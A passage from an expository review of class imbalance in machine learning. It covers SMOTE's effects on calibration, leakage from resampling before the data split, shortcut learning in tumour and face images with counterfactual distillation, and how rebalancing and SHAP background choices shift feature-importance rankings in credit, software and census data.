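The last fraction compares how common x is among positives with how common it is among negatives. If a researcher copies positives at random or deletes negatives at random, the share of positives changes from π to some π′, but this fraction stays about the same. A model that learns the new data perfectly therefore multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor:

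$$\text{factor}=\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 5% of the original examples are positive and the researcher rebalances to 50%. The odds go from 5 to 95, or 1/19, to 1, so rebalancing multiplies them by 19. A patient with a true risk of 5% then gets a predicted risk of 50%. A true risk of 1% becomes 16%, and 20% becomes 83%. In the preterm database the factor is 262/38 = 6.9, so a woman with a true risk of 5% would get a predicted risk of 27%.

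In this ideal case, rebalancing multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 19, so the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same. A threshold of 50% after rebalancing selects the same patients as a threshold of 5% before it, which is why rebalancing and moving the threshold often have similar effects. A researcher can correct the predicted odds by dividing them by 19.

Real models can depart from the formula in either direction. Liu measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across bins of predictions. For tree-based models, SMOTE raised it only from 0.052 to 0.061, while deleting examples of the larger class raised it to 0.186. Four of the five datasets had imbalance ratios between 1.9 and 3.2, so their factors were small. The fifth had a ratio of 70, yet SMOTE raised the error only from 0.008 to 0.019. This is probably because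 deep trees enclose the artificial points in small regions, so predictions elsewhere change little.

Deleting examples from that fifth dataset raised the error to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to having only about 50 training examples left, because a random sample of the same size gave nearly the same error. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of balance. The formula implies that balancing alone would turn a typical risk of 1.4% into 50%, which is enough to explain an error of this size.

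Dividing the odds, a correction designed for deleted examples, does not reliably repair a model trained with SMOTE. SMOTE adds new points between the old ones, which also changes how common each x is among the positives, and Liu found that the correction did not work in this case. Recalibration worked better. Liu used held-back training data to fit a curve that converts the model's scores into probabilities, which lowered the error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. It also lowered AUC from 0.867 to 0.848, slightly below the 0.850 of the model without SMOTE. Liu did not recalibrate the model without SMOTE, so the result does not show that SMOTE with recalibration is better than recalibration alone.

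Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature for studies that compare calibration with and without oversampling. Of the 14 they found, nine reported worse calibration with oversampling, four reported no harm and one reported mixed effects. The problem is most serious for logistic regression, where earlier research found that resampled models strongly overestimated risk. Few researchers would notice this problem, because only two of the 110 applications checked calibration.

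### What an explanation of a leaked model could show

No published study appears to have tested attributions on a model trained with SMOTE applied before the split. Roy calculated SHAP scores, but only for a model without leakage. The closest evidence is from Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, who used linear models to predict age, attention problems and reasoning ability from brain connections. When they duplicated 20% of the participants before the split, the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems rose by 0.28 in one dataset, from practically zero. Yet the coefficients of the leaky models stayed close to those of the models without leakage, with median correlations between 0.74 and 0.93 across datasets and outcomes, so inspecting them would have given little reason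 to suspect a fault.

A different kind of leakage changed the coefficients more. When Rosenblatt and colleagues chose the most predictive brain connections using all participants, including those in the test set, the coefficients' correlations with those of the sound models fell to between 0.39 and 0.72. Even then, only someone who has the sound model for comparison can see the change. Leakage may also have a larger effect on random forests or neural networks, which can memorise individual examples much better than a linear model can.

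SHAP would probably make meaningless features look important, because its scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for an example and its average output. If the leaked model's average output on the random data with five meaningless features is 0.50 and its output for one test example is 0.95, the five scores must add up to 0.45, so at least one feature looks important although none carries any information. On the preterm recordings, the credit would go to features such as frequency or irregularity, and a doctor could easily find a physiological reason for their importance. The scores would correctly describe what the model computes from its inputs. They can't show why the model does well, which is that the test example resembles artificial training points made from it, because SHAP assigns credit to features and not to training examples.

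Explanations might show indirect signs of leakage. On random data, the same feature would raise the output for one example and lower it for the next without any pattern. However, a model with real interactions between its features can look similar, and resampling can change feature scores even without leakage. Such signs would justify checking the data preparation but could not identify the error.

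Attributions can reveal leakage that comes from individual columns. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), which presents a water-quality monitoring dataset, describes a first version whose inputs included the columns that defined the label. SHAP assigned 99.7% of the total importance to those columns and their altered copies, exposing a fault that was not visible from the accuracy. Leakage from SMOTE comes from the relation between rows, so no column stands out in the attributions.

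Methods that score training examples are a better fit than methods that score features. *Datamodels* (2022) predicts a model's output for one test example from the list of examples it was trained on, giving each a weight. The training examples with the largest weights tend to look like the test example, so near-duplicates across the split show up. These methods vary in reliability. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) reports experiments that deliberately placed test images in the training data. One established method did poorly at finding them, and another got worse with a larger network. *STRIDE* (2026) describes a test that planted copies of mathematics problems in a language model's training text. A combination of two methods retrieved the planted copy for 74% of the problems, against about 1% by chance.

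All three concern copies or near-copies, but SMOTE poses a harder problem. A preterm recording in the test set has about ten synthetic examples made partly from it in the training set. Removing one would hardly change the prediction while the others remain, so each might get only a modest weight. The researcher would have to remove them all at once and retrain, which amounts to fixing the pipeline.

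### Checks on the pipeline

The most direct check is to read the code to see whether the resampling step receives anything besides training data. Software such as the Python library imbalanced-learn can also enforce the right order by letting researchers attach the resampling step to the classifier, so that resampling runs again on the training part of every fold. Researchers can also record the two parents of each artificial point and confirm that neither is in the test part.

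Readers can often detect synthetic examples in the test data without seeing the code, by counting the preterm cases in the results. The database has 38 preterm recordings, so one round of ten-fold cross-validation can test at most 38 preterm cases. If a paper's table of right and wrong predictions contains 262 of them, most must be artificial. Intharah and colleagues used this kind of arithmetic to identify the error in papers that did not describe their procedure. In 46 of the 110 applications, the test data had been resampled.

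Intharah and colleagues describe a privacy attack based on the fact that every SMOTE point lies on a line between two real ones. If three records lie exactly on one line, the middle one is almost certainly artificial. An auditor with access to the data could use the same test to search for artificial points, provided that nobody has rounded the values.

Another check is to shuffle the labels and rerun the whole procedure, including the resampling. A sound pipeline should then reach an AUC of about 0.5, and a result like the 0.95 on random data means that information is leaking. With only 38 preterm recordings, the researcher should shuffle many times and average the results. The check works for any model and can be run without knowing which step is at fault. To test whether SMOTE is responsible, the researcher can apply it after the split, to the training data only, or replace it with class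 weights, and see whether the score falls.

Both Roy and Sharma found that scaling the features before the split had almost no effect on the scores, and Sharma found the same for filling in missing values with the median. These steps still break the separation between training and test data, and they could matter more elsewhere, for example if the test data came from another hospital. But an average over all examples contains very little information about any one of them, while a synthetic point can lie right next to a test example and have the same label. Sharma therefore recommends asking what information from the test data can reach the model, and how directly.

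## Tumour slides and face photographs with very few examples of one class

SMOTE builds artificial examples from real ones, so if the real ones all happen to share an irrelevant property, the artificial ones share it too. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, argue that such coincidences partly explain why imbalanced data is hard to learn from. When a class has only a handful of examples, many rules unrelated to the class fit them as well as the correct rule does.

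### How scarcity creates a shortcut

Their argument starts from a feature that is unrelated to the class and present in half of all examples, like the result of a coin toss. In a dataset with n positives, the probability that all of them have the same value is

$$2\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}=2^{1-n}$$

because the first positive can have either value and each of the others has to match it. This is 1 in 16 for five positives and 1 in 512 for ten. Images have a great many irrelevant properties. Among 1,000 independent ones, about 62 would have the same value in all five positives, and about 2 would have the same value in all ten.

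Negatives can expose such a coincidence. Suppose all five positive images are slightly tilted. With only five negatives, there is a 1 in 32 chance that none of them is tilted, so about 2 of the 62 coincidental features would separate the classes perfectly. With 50 negatives, almost certainly none would. The observed share of tilted negatives also tends to get closer to the true value of one half with more negatives, as its standard error falls from about 22 percentage points with 5 negatives to 7 with 50 and 2 with 500.

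The benefit of adding negatives shrinks quickly, partly because halving the standard error takes four times as many. However many the researcher adds, a tilt still appears in all of the positives and half of the negatives, so it looks twice as common among positives, and only more positives can correct that. A model can also combine coincidences. If it uses six of the 62 features, only about one negative in 64 will match the positives on all six, so the model can separate 50 negatives from the positives almost perfectly.

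Hackstein and Bender add two practical limits. First, severe imbalance disrupts training and makes a network learn mainly the features of the larger class. Second, some cues are so rare among negatives that adding more negatives doesn't teach the network to ignore them. For example, more photographs without horses would hardly ever have carried the copyright tag, so adding them would only have strengthened the link between the tag and horses.

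The formula describes very small classes, but Hackstein and Bender's experiments use 100 or 200 positives. With that many, it is practically impossible for an irrelevant feature to have the same value in every positive by chance. Weaker coincidences still occur. Among 1,000 irrelevant features, the most uneven would typically have the same value in about two thirds of 100 positives. A network that computes many thousands of features could add up many of these weaker coincidences, but the formula does not show how often that happens.

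### A hospital cue in tumour images

Camelyon17 is a collection of small images cut from microscope slides, and the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread. The slides come from several hospitals, whose stains and scanners give the images different colours, so a classifier can use the hospital as a shortcut, as with the X-rays. Hackstein and Bender selected images so that 90 of the 100 tumour images and 10% of the healthy ones had a hospital cue. They then varied the number of healthy images.

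The table shows how informative the cue is with 1,000 healthy images, and how two ways of balancing the classes by deleting images would affect this. The likelihood ratio is the share of tumour images with the cue divided by the share of healthy images with it.

| | Tumour, cue | Tumour, no cue | Healthy, cue | Healthy, no cue | Chance that an image with the cue shows a tumour | Likelihood ratio |
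|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As selected | 90 | 10 | 100 | 900 | 47% | 9 |
| Classes balanced | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 9 |
| Groups balanced | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 1 |

By Bayes' rule, as with the preterm risks, the odds that an image with the cue shows a tumour are 100/1,000 × 9 = 0.9 before balancing, a probability of 47%. Balancing the classes raises the first factor to 1 and leaves the second at 9, so the probability rises to 90%. A classifier that used only the cue would then be right on 90% of the balanced training data. Balancing the four groups makes the cue useless for predicting the class but leaves only 40 of the 1,100 images.

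Hackstein and Bender used class-balanced training batches and measured average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies. It was lowest with equal numbers of tumour and healthy images, rose with a moderate surplus of healthy ones, and fell again when healthy images outnumbered tumour images 30 to 1. The cue had a likelihood ratio of 9 throughout, so the extra images can't have made it less informative. They probably helped the network learn more about tissue, which gave it a better alternative to the cue. Because the researchers built the cue into the data, the experiment shows how extra healthy images affect an existing shortcut but does not test whether scarcity of one class creates a shortcut.

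### Balancing classes and balancing groups

Work on group balancing usually reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group the classifier handles worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced a widely used version of group DRO, a method that gives more weight during training to groups with high error. A common test is to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues counted 22,880 blond women in the training data but only 1,387 blond men, against 71,629 women and 66,874 men with other hair colours (*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, 2021). So 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. Balancing the blond and non-blond classes would change these shares to 65% and 11%, so sex would still be a very useful cue for a classifier.

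Idrissi and colleagues compared simple balancing with group DRO on CelebA and three other datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Training method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | No | 79.7% | 73.5% |
| Delete from the larger class | No | 79.9% | 69.6% |
| Draw the smaller class more often | No | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Draw smaller groups more often | Yes | 84.3% | 78.4% |
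| Delete from larger groups | Yes | 85.6% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 80.5% |

On CelebA, the differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, but the methods that use groups do better on average. Every method in the table used group labels to choose the final model, even if it trained without them. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 10 to 24 points lower, depending on the method. They conclude that group labels matter most for choosing a model.

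Class balancing can also make a small group smaller. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) shows this with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds. Landbirds are the larger class, but only 184 of them are on water. Cutting the class to the size of the smaller one leaves about 56 of these, and worst-group accuracy falls. Deletion helped on CelebA, where the rarest group is blond men. They belong to the smaller class, so deleting from the larger class keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. Drawing the smaller class more often also worked at first on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training. LaBonte and colleagues think the network overfitted to the few blond men because it was trained on them repeatedly.

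Class balancing can therefore help even though it leaves the likelihood ratio of a cue unchanged. In the hospital example, it raises the share of tumour images without the cue from 0.9% to 5%. This kind of partial group balancing may also explain a puzzling result. Refitting only the last layer of a trained network on held-out data often improves worst-group accuracy, and it seemed to do so even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the group proportions in both sets and found that refitting helped substantially only when the held-out groups were better balanced. Some earlier successes had come from class balancing or from giving more weight to examples that the network got wrong, both of which favour small groups. But on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs,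 worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

Giving a small group more weight adds no new examples of it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network on 800 Camelyon17 images in which the hospital matched the class in all but 16 images, eight in each class. The network classified every training image correctly, including the 16 exceptions, but only 9% of new images in its worst group, so it had evidently memorised the exceptions. Reweighting can do little at that point, because multiplying a near-zero error by nine still gives a small error.

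With so few examples, it is also hard to choose between corrected models. Delzer and Bender's validation set had two images in each rare group, and a model that guesses at random gets both images in a group right a quarter of the time. Researchers who try dozens of settings are likely to find one that looks good by luck.

In some cases, imbalance even helps. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. A network could use a shortcut by checking only whether the largest number is odd or even. When the shortcut gave the right answer in half of the training examples, and so was useless, none of 30 two-layer networks learned to correctly classify every test example on which it fails. When it was right in 90%, 23 of 30 did at some point in training. Among single-layer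 networks, the number that succeeded fell from 10 of 30 to none. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a network fits the examples that follow the shortcut, those examples stop influencing training and the exceptions dominate. Their networks had about 1,600 exceptions to learn from, so the result is weak evidence for what happens with a group of eight or ten.

*BiasFlow* (2026) points out that high worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network's internal features have stopped responding to the cue.

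### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Group balancing requires someone to know the cue and label it in every image. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced counterfactual knowledge distillation, which needs no such labels. The method uses counterfactual explanations to find the cue and then correct the classifier. "Distillation" means transferring knowledge from a teacher to the classifier.

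The researcher first trains a classifier on the imbalanced data. A generator then makes counterfactuals, which are versions of the images altered so that the classifier assigns them to the other class. For a tumour image with the hospital cue, the generator might remove the tumour cells or only shift the colours towards those of the other hospital. A teacher, ideally a pathologist, then decides what the altered image shows. If the tumour is gone, the label becomes "healthy". If only the colours have changed, the image still shows a tumour, but the classifier now classifies it as healthy. This false counterfactual reveals that the classifier uses colour as a shortcut. The researcher adds the image to the training data with the teacher's label and continues training.

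False counterfactuals add images to the groups that had few. Suppose the generator adds recoloured copies, without the cue, of 80 of the 90 tumour images that have it, and copies, with the cue, of 800 of the 900 healthy images that lack it. The dataset then has 90 tumour images with the cue and 90 without, and 900 healthy images with it and 900 without. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1, as it does with group balancing, but the researcher doesn't delete any images. The new images also vary as much as their originals, whereas sampling more often from the ten original tumour images that lack the cue only repeats the same ten.

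Hackstein and Bender add all the counterfactuals the teacher has labelled, but Delzer and Bender add only the false ones, because a true counterfactual usually belongs to a group that is already large.

The generator is the most delicate part, because changes too small for people to see are often enough to change a network's answer, and they reveal nothing about the features it normally uses. Hackstein and Bender use the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), which Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) designed to avoid such changes in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. SCE keeps images realistic with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures like those in the data. It also trains a smoother copy of the classifier, which it uses to decide how to change the image, so that small irregularities in the original classifier have less influence.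 At each step it restores parts of the image that do not need to change. If it makes a second counterfactual from the same image, it blocks the changes it made in the first, so it has to look for another feature.

### Results on Camelyon17 and CelebA

In their main experiments, Hackstein and Bender used 100 or 200 positives and up to 30 times as many negatives. They removed the differences between hospitals from the Camelyon17 data, so any remaining shortcuts were ones they had not planted. The two CelebA tasks were to recognise smiling people and to recognise men. They started with a ResNet18, a fairly small network pretrained on ImageNet, and made counterfactuals for 1,000 images.

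The table compares F1 scores. Batch balancing puts equal numbers of both classes in each training batch, and the counterfactual method starts from a classifier trained this way. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently and correctly.

| Task | Positives | Imbalance ratio | Batch balancing | Focal loss | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
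| Tumour | 100 | 10 | 87.8% | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| Tumour | 100 | 30 | 86.8% | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| Tumour | 200 | 10 | 92.7% | 92.9% | 93.6% |
| Tumour | 200 | 30 | 91.5% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
| Smiling | 100 | 10 | 77.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Smiling | 100 | 30 | 81.3% | 80.1% | 88.4% |
| Smiling | 200 | 10 | 85.0% | 83.5% | 88.0% |
| Smiling | 200 | 30 | 87.3% | 82.6% | 88.7% |
| Male | 100 | 10 | 80.1% | 85.7% | 88.1% |
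| Male | 100 | 30 | 82.2% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Male | 200 | 10 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 92.1% |
| Male | 200 | 30 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 90.2% |

Counterfactual distillation has the highest score in eleven of these settings and ties with batch balancing in the twelfth. Its average gain over batch balancing is 6.8 points with 100 positives and 1.7 points with 200. This fits the idea that scarcity was the problem, although classifiers with 200 positives also had less room to improve. The paper reports one score per setting and not the variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

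An F1 score can't show why a classifier improved. Hackstein and Bender attribute the gains to removing shortcuts, but they do not report how many counterfactuals were false or which features had changed. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence because it tested the method on known cues. With 1,000 Camelyon17 images and a correlation of 0.96 between hospital and class, the method raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%. For blond hair on CelebA, with sex as the cue, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.1%. The gain was smaller, from 70.6% to 75.2%, when the classifier used the representation of UNI, a foundation model for tissue images.

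Bender and colleagues also applied the method to counting egg follicles in rat ovaries, which is done to test whether chemicals are toxic. Growing follicles have more layers of cells than dormant ones and are usually larger. The original classifier relied on size, and its counterfactuals changed the size of the follicle. After the correction, the counterfactuals changed the cells inside the follicle, which are what a biologist would look at.

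### Teachers, generators and more than two classes

Hackstein and Bender used "oracle" models, classifiers trained on better data for the same task, to judge the counterfactuals in place of a human expert. The oracle's labels gave the corrected classifier information from this better data, which the classifiers with batch balancing and focal loss never had. A fairer comparison would add 1,000 other generated images, labelled by the oracle, to the training data of the competing methods. Someone who already had a good oracle could use it directly, so the method is mainly of interest if a person can take the oracle's place.

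Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher, who improved the classifier, but the task was to judge the brightness of a square on a plain background. With a teacher who answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing. Correct labels are therefore essential, and we don't yet know how reliably pathologists can label artificial tissue that may look slightly wrong.

The choice of generator matters just as much. Bender and colleagues repeated their Camelyon17 test with three older generators in place of SCE. Average group accuracy stayed at 55.3% with one and fell to 50.8% and 48.4% with the others. If a generator can't change colour convincingly, the teacher never sees the shortcut. The shortage of images may affect the generator too, since Delzer and Bender trained theirs on the same few images as the classifier.

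SCE does not always work either. In one of Delzer and Bender's nine settings, a version of Camelyon17 in which only one of the four groups was rare, average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Average group accuracy rose in the other eight settings.

All these experiments had two classes, so each image could be changed to only one other class. With ten classes, a full search would cover nine other classes per image, and the generator would have to make, and the teacher evaluate, nine times as many counterfactuals. Delzer and Bender warn that this could quickly become impractical, and generating counterfactuals already made the method the most computationally demanding of those they tested.

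## Loan, software and census records: how rebalancing and binning change feature scores

Rebalancing and other preparation steps can change which features look important, sometimes with almost no change in the predictions. This matters for tables of records because people use feature scores to justify decisions, such as refusing a loan, or to decide what to fix.

### Rare defaults and unstable explanations

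Few borrowers default, so loan data are usually imbalanced. In *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) made defaults progressively rarer in data on British home loans from 2016 to 2020, then explained the resulting models with LIME and SHAP. With both methods, explanations became less stable as defaults became rarer. Two public loan datasets gave similar results.

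An explanation is stable if it stays about the same when researchers repeat the procedure for the same loan. Chen and colleagues measured stability in four ways. The variable stability index measures whether repeated runs select the same features, and the coefficient stability index measures whether they give those features similar weights. Both come from earlier work on LIME. The coefficient of variation compares the sizes of the scores, and sequential rank agreement compares their order.

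The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a feature's scores divided by their mean. If a borrower's income has scores of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 in three runs, its coefficient is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. A trivial feature with scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.006 has a coefficient of 0.88. An average over all features can therefore depend largely on those that hardly matter.

Sequential rank agreement is the average variance, across runs, in the ranks of features that come near the top in at least one run. Despite the name, a higher value means less agreement. Suppose income ranks first, first and second in three runs, and debt ranks third, second and first. Both count even if the researcher considers only first places, because each came first at least once. Their ranks have variances of 0.33 and 1, which average 0.67.

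*Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) applied the last two measures to four types of classifier, each in an ordinary and a cost-sensitive version. A cost-sensitive classifier is trained to reduce the money lost through errors. The study set the cost of a missed default at 75% of the loan, so missing one default on a £20,000 loan counted as much as missing ten on £2,000 loans. Averaged over four datasets, cost-sensitive gradient boosting cut the expected cost by 55% compared with giving every applicant the average risk, while the ordinary version cut it by 29%. The cost-sensitive version had a lower AUC, at 0.80 against 0.84.

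The explanations of the cost-sensitive classifiers were significantly less stable, particularly when defaults were rare. This is possibly because a few large loans dominate the training of these classifiers, so the explanations depend more on which of those loans are in the training data. These classifiers also make considerably different predictions from the ordinary ones, so their explanations differ too, as expected.

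Ballegeer and colleagues varied the default rate from 1% to 30% while keeping the size of the training set fixed, so lower rates also meant fewer defaults. This makes it hard to tell whether the class ratio or the number of defaults causes the instability at low rates. They retrained each classifier on 25 random samples per rate. Their smallest dataset has 1,000 loans, 300 of them in default. Setting aside 300 loans for testing leaves 700 for training, about 210 of them in default. At a rate of 30%, every sample contains all 210 defaults. At 1%, each sample contains seven, and two random samples share only 0.23 defaults on average. Explanations would therefore vary more at 1% even if the class ratio had no effect of its own. Keeping the same number of defaults and adding more good loans would test the ratio separately. The distinction may not matter much for a bank, since a low default rate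 usually also means few defaults to learn from.

*A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) also measures how much feature rankings change when the data change slightly, and concludes that good predictions alone do not make a credit model reliable.

### Rebalancing in models of software defects

Software teams train models to predict which modules (parts of a program) contain defects. They also use these models to learn which features are associated with defects. For example, if complexity is the most important feature, a team may decide to write simpler code.

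Tantithamthavorn, Hassan and Matsumoto (2018), in *The Impact of Class Rebalancing Techniques on the Performance and Interpretation*, tested whether rebalancing changes such conclusions. They used 101 datasets, seven types of classifier and four rebalancing methods, including SMOTE, random copying and random deletion. They rebalanced only the training data and repeated every comparison on 100 random samples. Before training, they removed features strongly correlated with others, so correlated inputs are probably not the main cause of their results.

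Copying, deletion and SMOTE hardly affected how well the models ranked modules. AUC changed by between −0.8 and 0.5 percentage points in the middle half of cases, and never by more than a 4-point drop or a 7-point rise. But at the usual threshold of 50%, the share of defects detected rose by an average of 18 points with deletion, 10 with SMOTE and 7 with copying, and false alarms increased too.

Rebalancing changed which features were important much more than it changed AUC. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues grouped features of about equal importance, so several could share the top rank. With random forests, only 68% to 71% of the features in the top rank after rebalancing had also been there before. The figure was 55% to 62% with logistic regression and 23% to 34% with neural networks. The researchers recommend against rebalancing when the purpose is to understand defects.

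Part of this change may come from the importance measure, permutation importance scored by the share of modules misclassified at a 50% threshold. Rebalancing raises the predicted risks, so different modules lie near the threshold, and a feature can gain or lose importance even if the model still ranks the modules in the same order.

Suppose 174 of a program's 1,000 modules are defective, and a model predicts defects using only whether a module is very large and whether someone changed it recently. Balancing the classes multiplies the predicted odds of a defect by 826/174, or about 4.7.

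| Modules | Number | Defective | Predicted risk before rebalancing | Predicted risk after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither large nor recently changed | 450 | 9 | 2% | 9% |
| Recently changed only | 450 | 90 | 20% | 54% |
| Large only | 50 | 30 | 60% | 88% |
| Large and recently changed | 50 | 45 | 90% | 98% |

Before rebalancing, the model flags only the large modules. Shuffling size raises the error rate by 11.5 percentage points. Shuffling recent changes has no effect, because it never moves a module across the threshold. After rebalancing, the model also flags the 450 recently changed modules. Shuffling size now raises the error rate by 5.2 points and shuffling recent changes raises it by 8.1, so recent changes becomes the more important feature. Rebalancing doesn't change the order of the four rows or the AUC. Importance measured by the fall in AUC would therefore have stayed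 the same for both features.

This effect can't explain everything, because real models learn somewhat different rules when trained on rebalanced data. The comparison also lacks a baseline. Neural networks can vary considerably between training runs, so their top features might have changed substantially without any rebalancing. Averaging over 100 samples reduces this variation, but it would help to know how well two such averages agree when the data preparation is the same.

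### A loan dataset where the ranking hardly changed

Liu, whose study of calibration after SMOTE was discussed with the preterm births, also compared SHAP scores with and without SMOTE. The comparison was small, using gradient boosting on one dataset of 1,000 German loans. The two importance rankings had a rank correlation of 0.96, and the top features kept their order. Liu suggests that SMOTE changed the scale of the probabilities but left most of what the model had learned intact.

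The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 101 software datasets | One loan dataset |
| Share of the rare class | Below 30% in most datasets | 30% |
| Classifiers | Seven types | Gradient boosting |
| Rebalancing | Four methods | SMOTE |
| Importance of a feature | Rise in errors at a threshold of 50% after shuffling | Average size of its SHAP scores for the predicted probability |
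| Comparison | Features in the top rank | Rank correlation over 48 columns |

The importance measure is probably a major reason for the different results, because SHAP scores for a probability do not depend on a threshold. The way of comparing rankings also matters, because a rank correlation over 48 columns depends little on the order of the top few. If the ten most important columns appeared in reverse order and the other 38 stayed in place, the correlation would still be 0.98. Liu's other observation, that the top features kept their order, is therefore more useful evidence than the correlation.

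The loan dataset is only mildly imbalanced, so SMOTE had relatively little to add. This may also have contributed, although the software study gives only weak support for it. In that study, a regression explained just 15% of the variation in how well the top features agreed. The type of classifier accounted for 79% of that explained variation, and the share of defective modules for only 4%.

SMOTE can also change the importance of features before anyone trains a model. In *K-IPO*, Tyrovolas, Sofotasios and colleagues (2026) ranked features by the ANOVA F-score, which compares the distance between the class averages with the spread inside each class. They oversampled 20 datasets with variants of SMOTE and compared the rankings before and after using Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. Tau ranged from 0.33 to 1.00. The lowest value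 came from a dataset with 12 features, so about 22 of its 66 pairs swapped. Interpolation can cause this because points between two real examples are less spread out than the examples themselves, and the effect can differ between features.

The paper's own method, K-IPO, generates artificial examples in batches and accepts a batch only if the F-score ranking stays close enough to the original. It had the best or joint best tau on all 20 datasets, as expected, since it selects batches for ranking similarity. It took 9.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 for SMOTE. Whether keeping the original ranking is desirable depends on how reliable that ranking was. One dataset has only 65 examples of the smaller class, so its original ranking may be partly due to chance.

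### The class mix of SHAP's background data

A person's SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that person and its average output on the background data. Changing the share of each class in the background data changes this average, and therefore the scores, even if the model stays the same.

Suppose a hospital model gives patients who later die an average predicted risk of 40% and survivors 7%. If 8.8% of the background patients died, the average predicted risk across the background is about 10%. If half died, it is 23.5%. For a patient with a predicted risk of 15%, the feature scores add up to +5 percentage points with the first background and −8.5 with the second.

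A single feature's score can change sign in the same way. In a linear model, the score is the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the background average. Suppose blood urea averages 25 among survivors and 40 among patients who died, and each unit adds 0.01 to the output. The background average is 26.3 if 8.8% of the background patients died and 32.5 if half did. For a patient with a value of 30, urea's score is +0.037 with the first background and −0.025 with the second. A doctor might conclude that urea raises the patient's risk in the first case and lowers it in the second, although the patient and the model are the same.

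In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) propose using equal numbers from both classes, both in the background data and among the patients whose scores the analyst averages. Balancing the averaged patients affects overall importance. If a feature's scores have an average size of 0.20 for patients who died and 0.01 for survivors, its overall importance is 0.027 with the real class mix and 0.105 with a balanced one. A feature whose scores have an average size of 0.05 in both groups would rank above it with the real mix and below it with the balanced one.

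They tested the proposal on the intensive care records of 44,918 patients, 8.8% of whom died, using a neural network with an AUC of 0.83. They marked 14 points in plots of the SHAP scores that did not follow the general trend, such as an older patient whose age seemed to lower the risk of death. Balancing the background removed 11 of them, and balancing the explained patients removed two more. They consider the last point, from a patient with an unusually high chloride level, a real outlier. Models trained on only the top-ranked features also predicted deaths better when the ranking came from balanced data.

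These results make balancing worth trying, but they don't prove that the balanced scores are more accurate. A point that departs from the trend can be correct if the effect of age depends on the patient's other values. The test would have been stronger if it had compared several random backgrounds with the same class mix, because a new sample alone might remove some odd points.

The right background depends on what the user wants to know. A background with the real class mix helps explain why a patient's risk differs from a typical patient's. A balanced background gives both outcomes equal weight, which may suit a study of what separates them. The background can also contain only negatives, as in DeGrave and colleagues' heatmaps of X-rays. If analysts rebalance the training data and then use them as the background, they change both the model and the reference point, so they can't tell which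 change affected the scores.

### Ages in bins and categories in columns

Hwang and colleagues studied how binning and the coding of categories affect SHAP. In one of their datasets, which has 46,144 people from Virginia, the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, age was the most important feature. After they sorted ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its range, age fell to fifth place, although the model and its prediction for this person did not change.

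They also retrained the model on binned ages, which is a different test because the model itself can change. With few bins, the model has less information about age, so age should matter less. Age's average importance did rise with the number of bins. For some people, age's importance rank differed by as many as 20 places from its rank in a model trained on exact ages.

A feature can move 20 places, even with only eight original features, because the researchers turned each category into a separate column. This common step, called one-hot encoding, can itself change a ranking. Suppose occupation has a total importance of 0.30, spread evenly over 15 columns. Each column then has an importance of 0.02 and ranks below an age column with 0.05, although occupation as a whole is six times as important as age. Hwang and colleagues therefore add up the scores of all the columns for race before they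 rank it.

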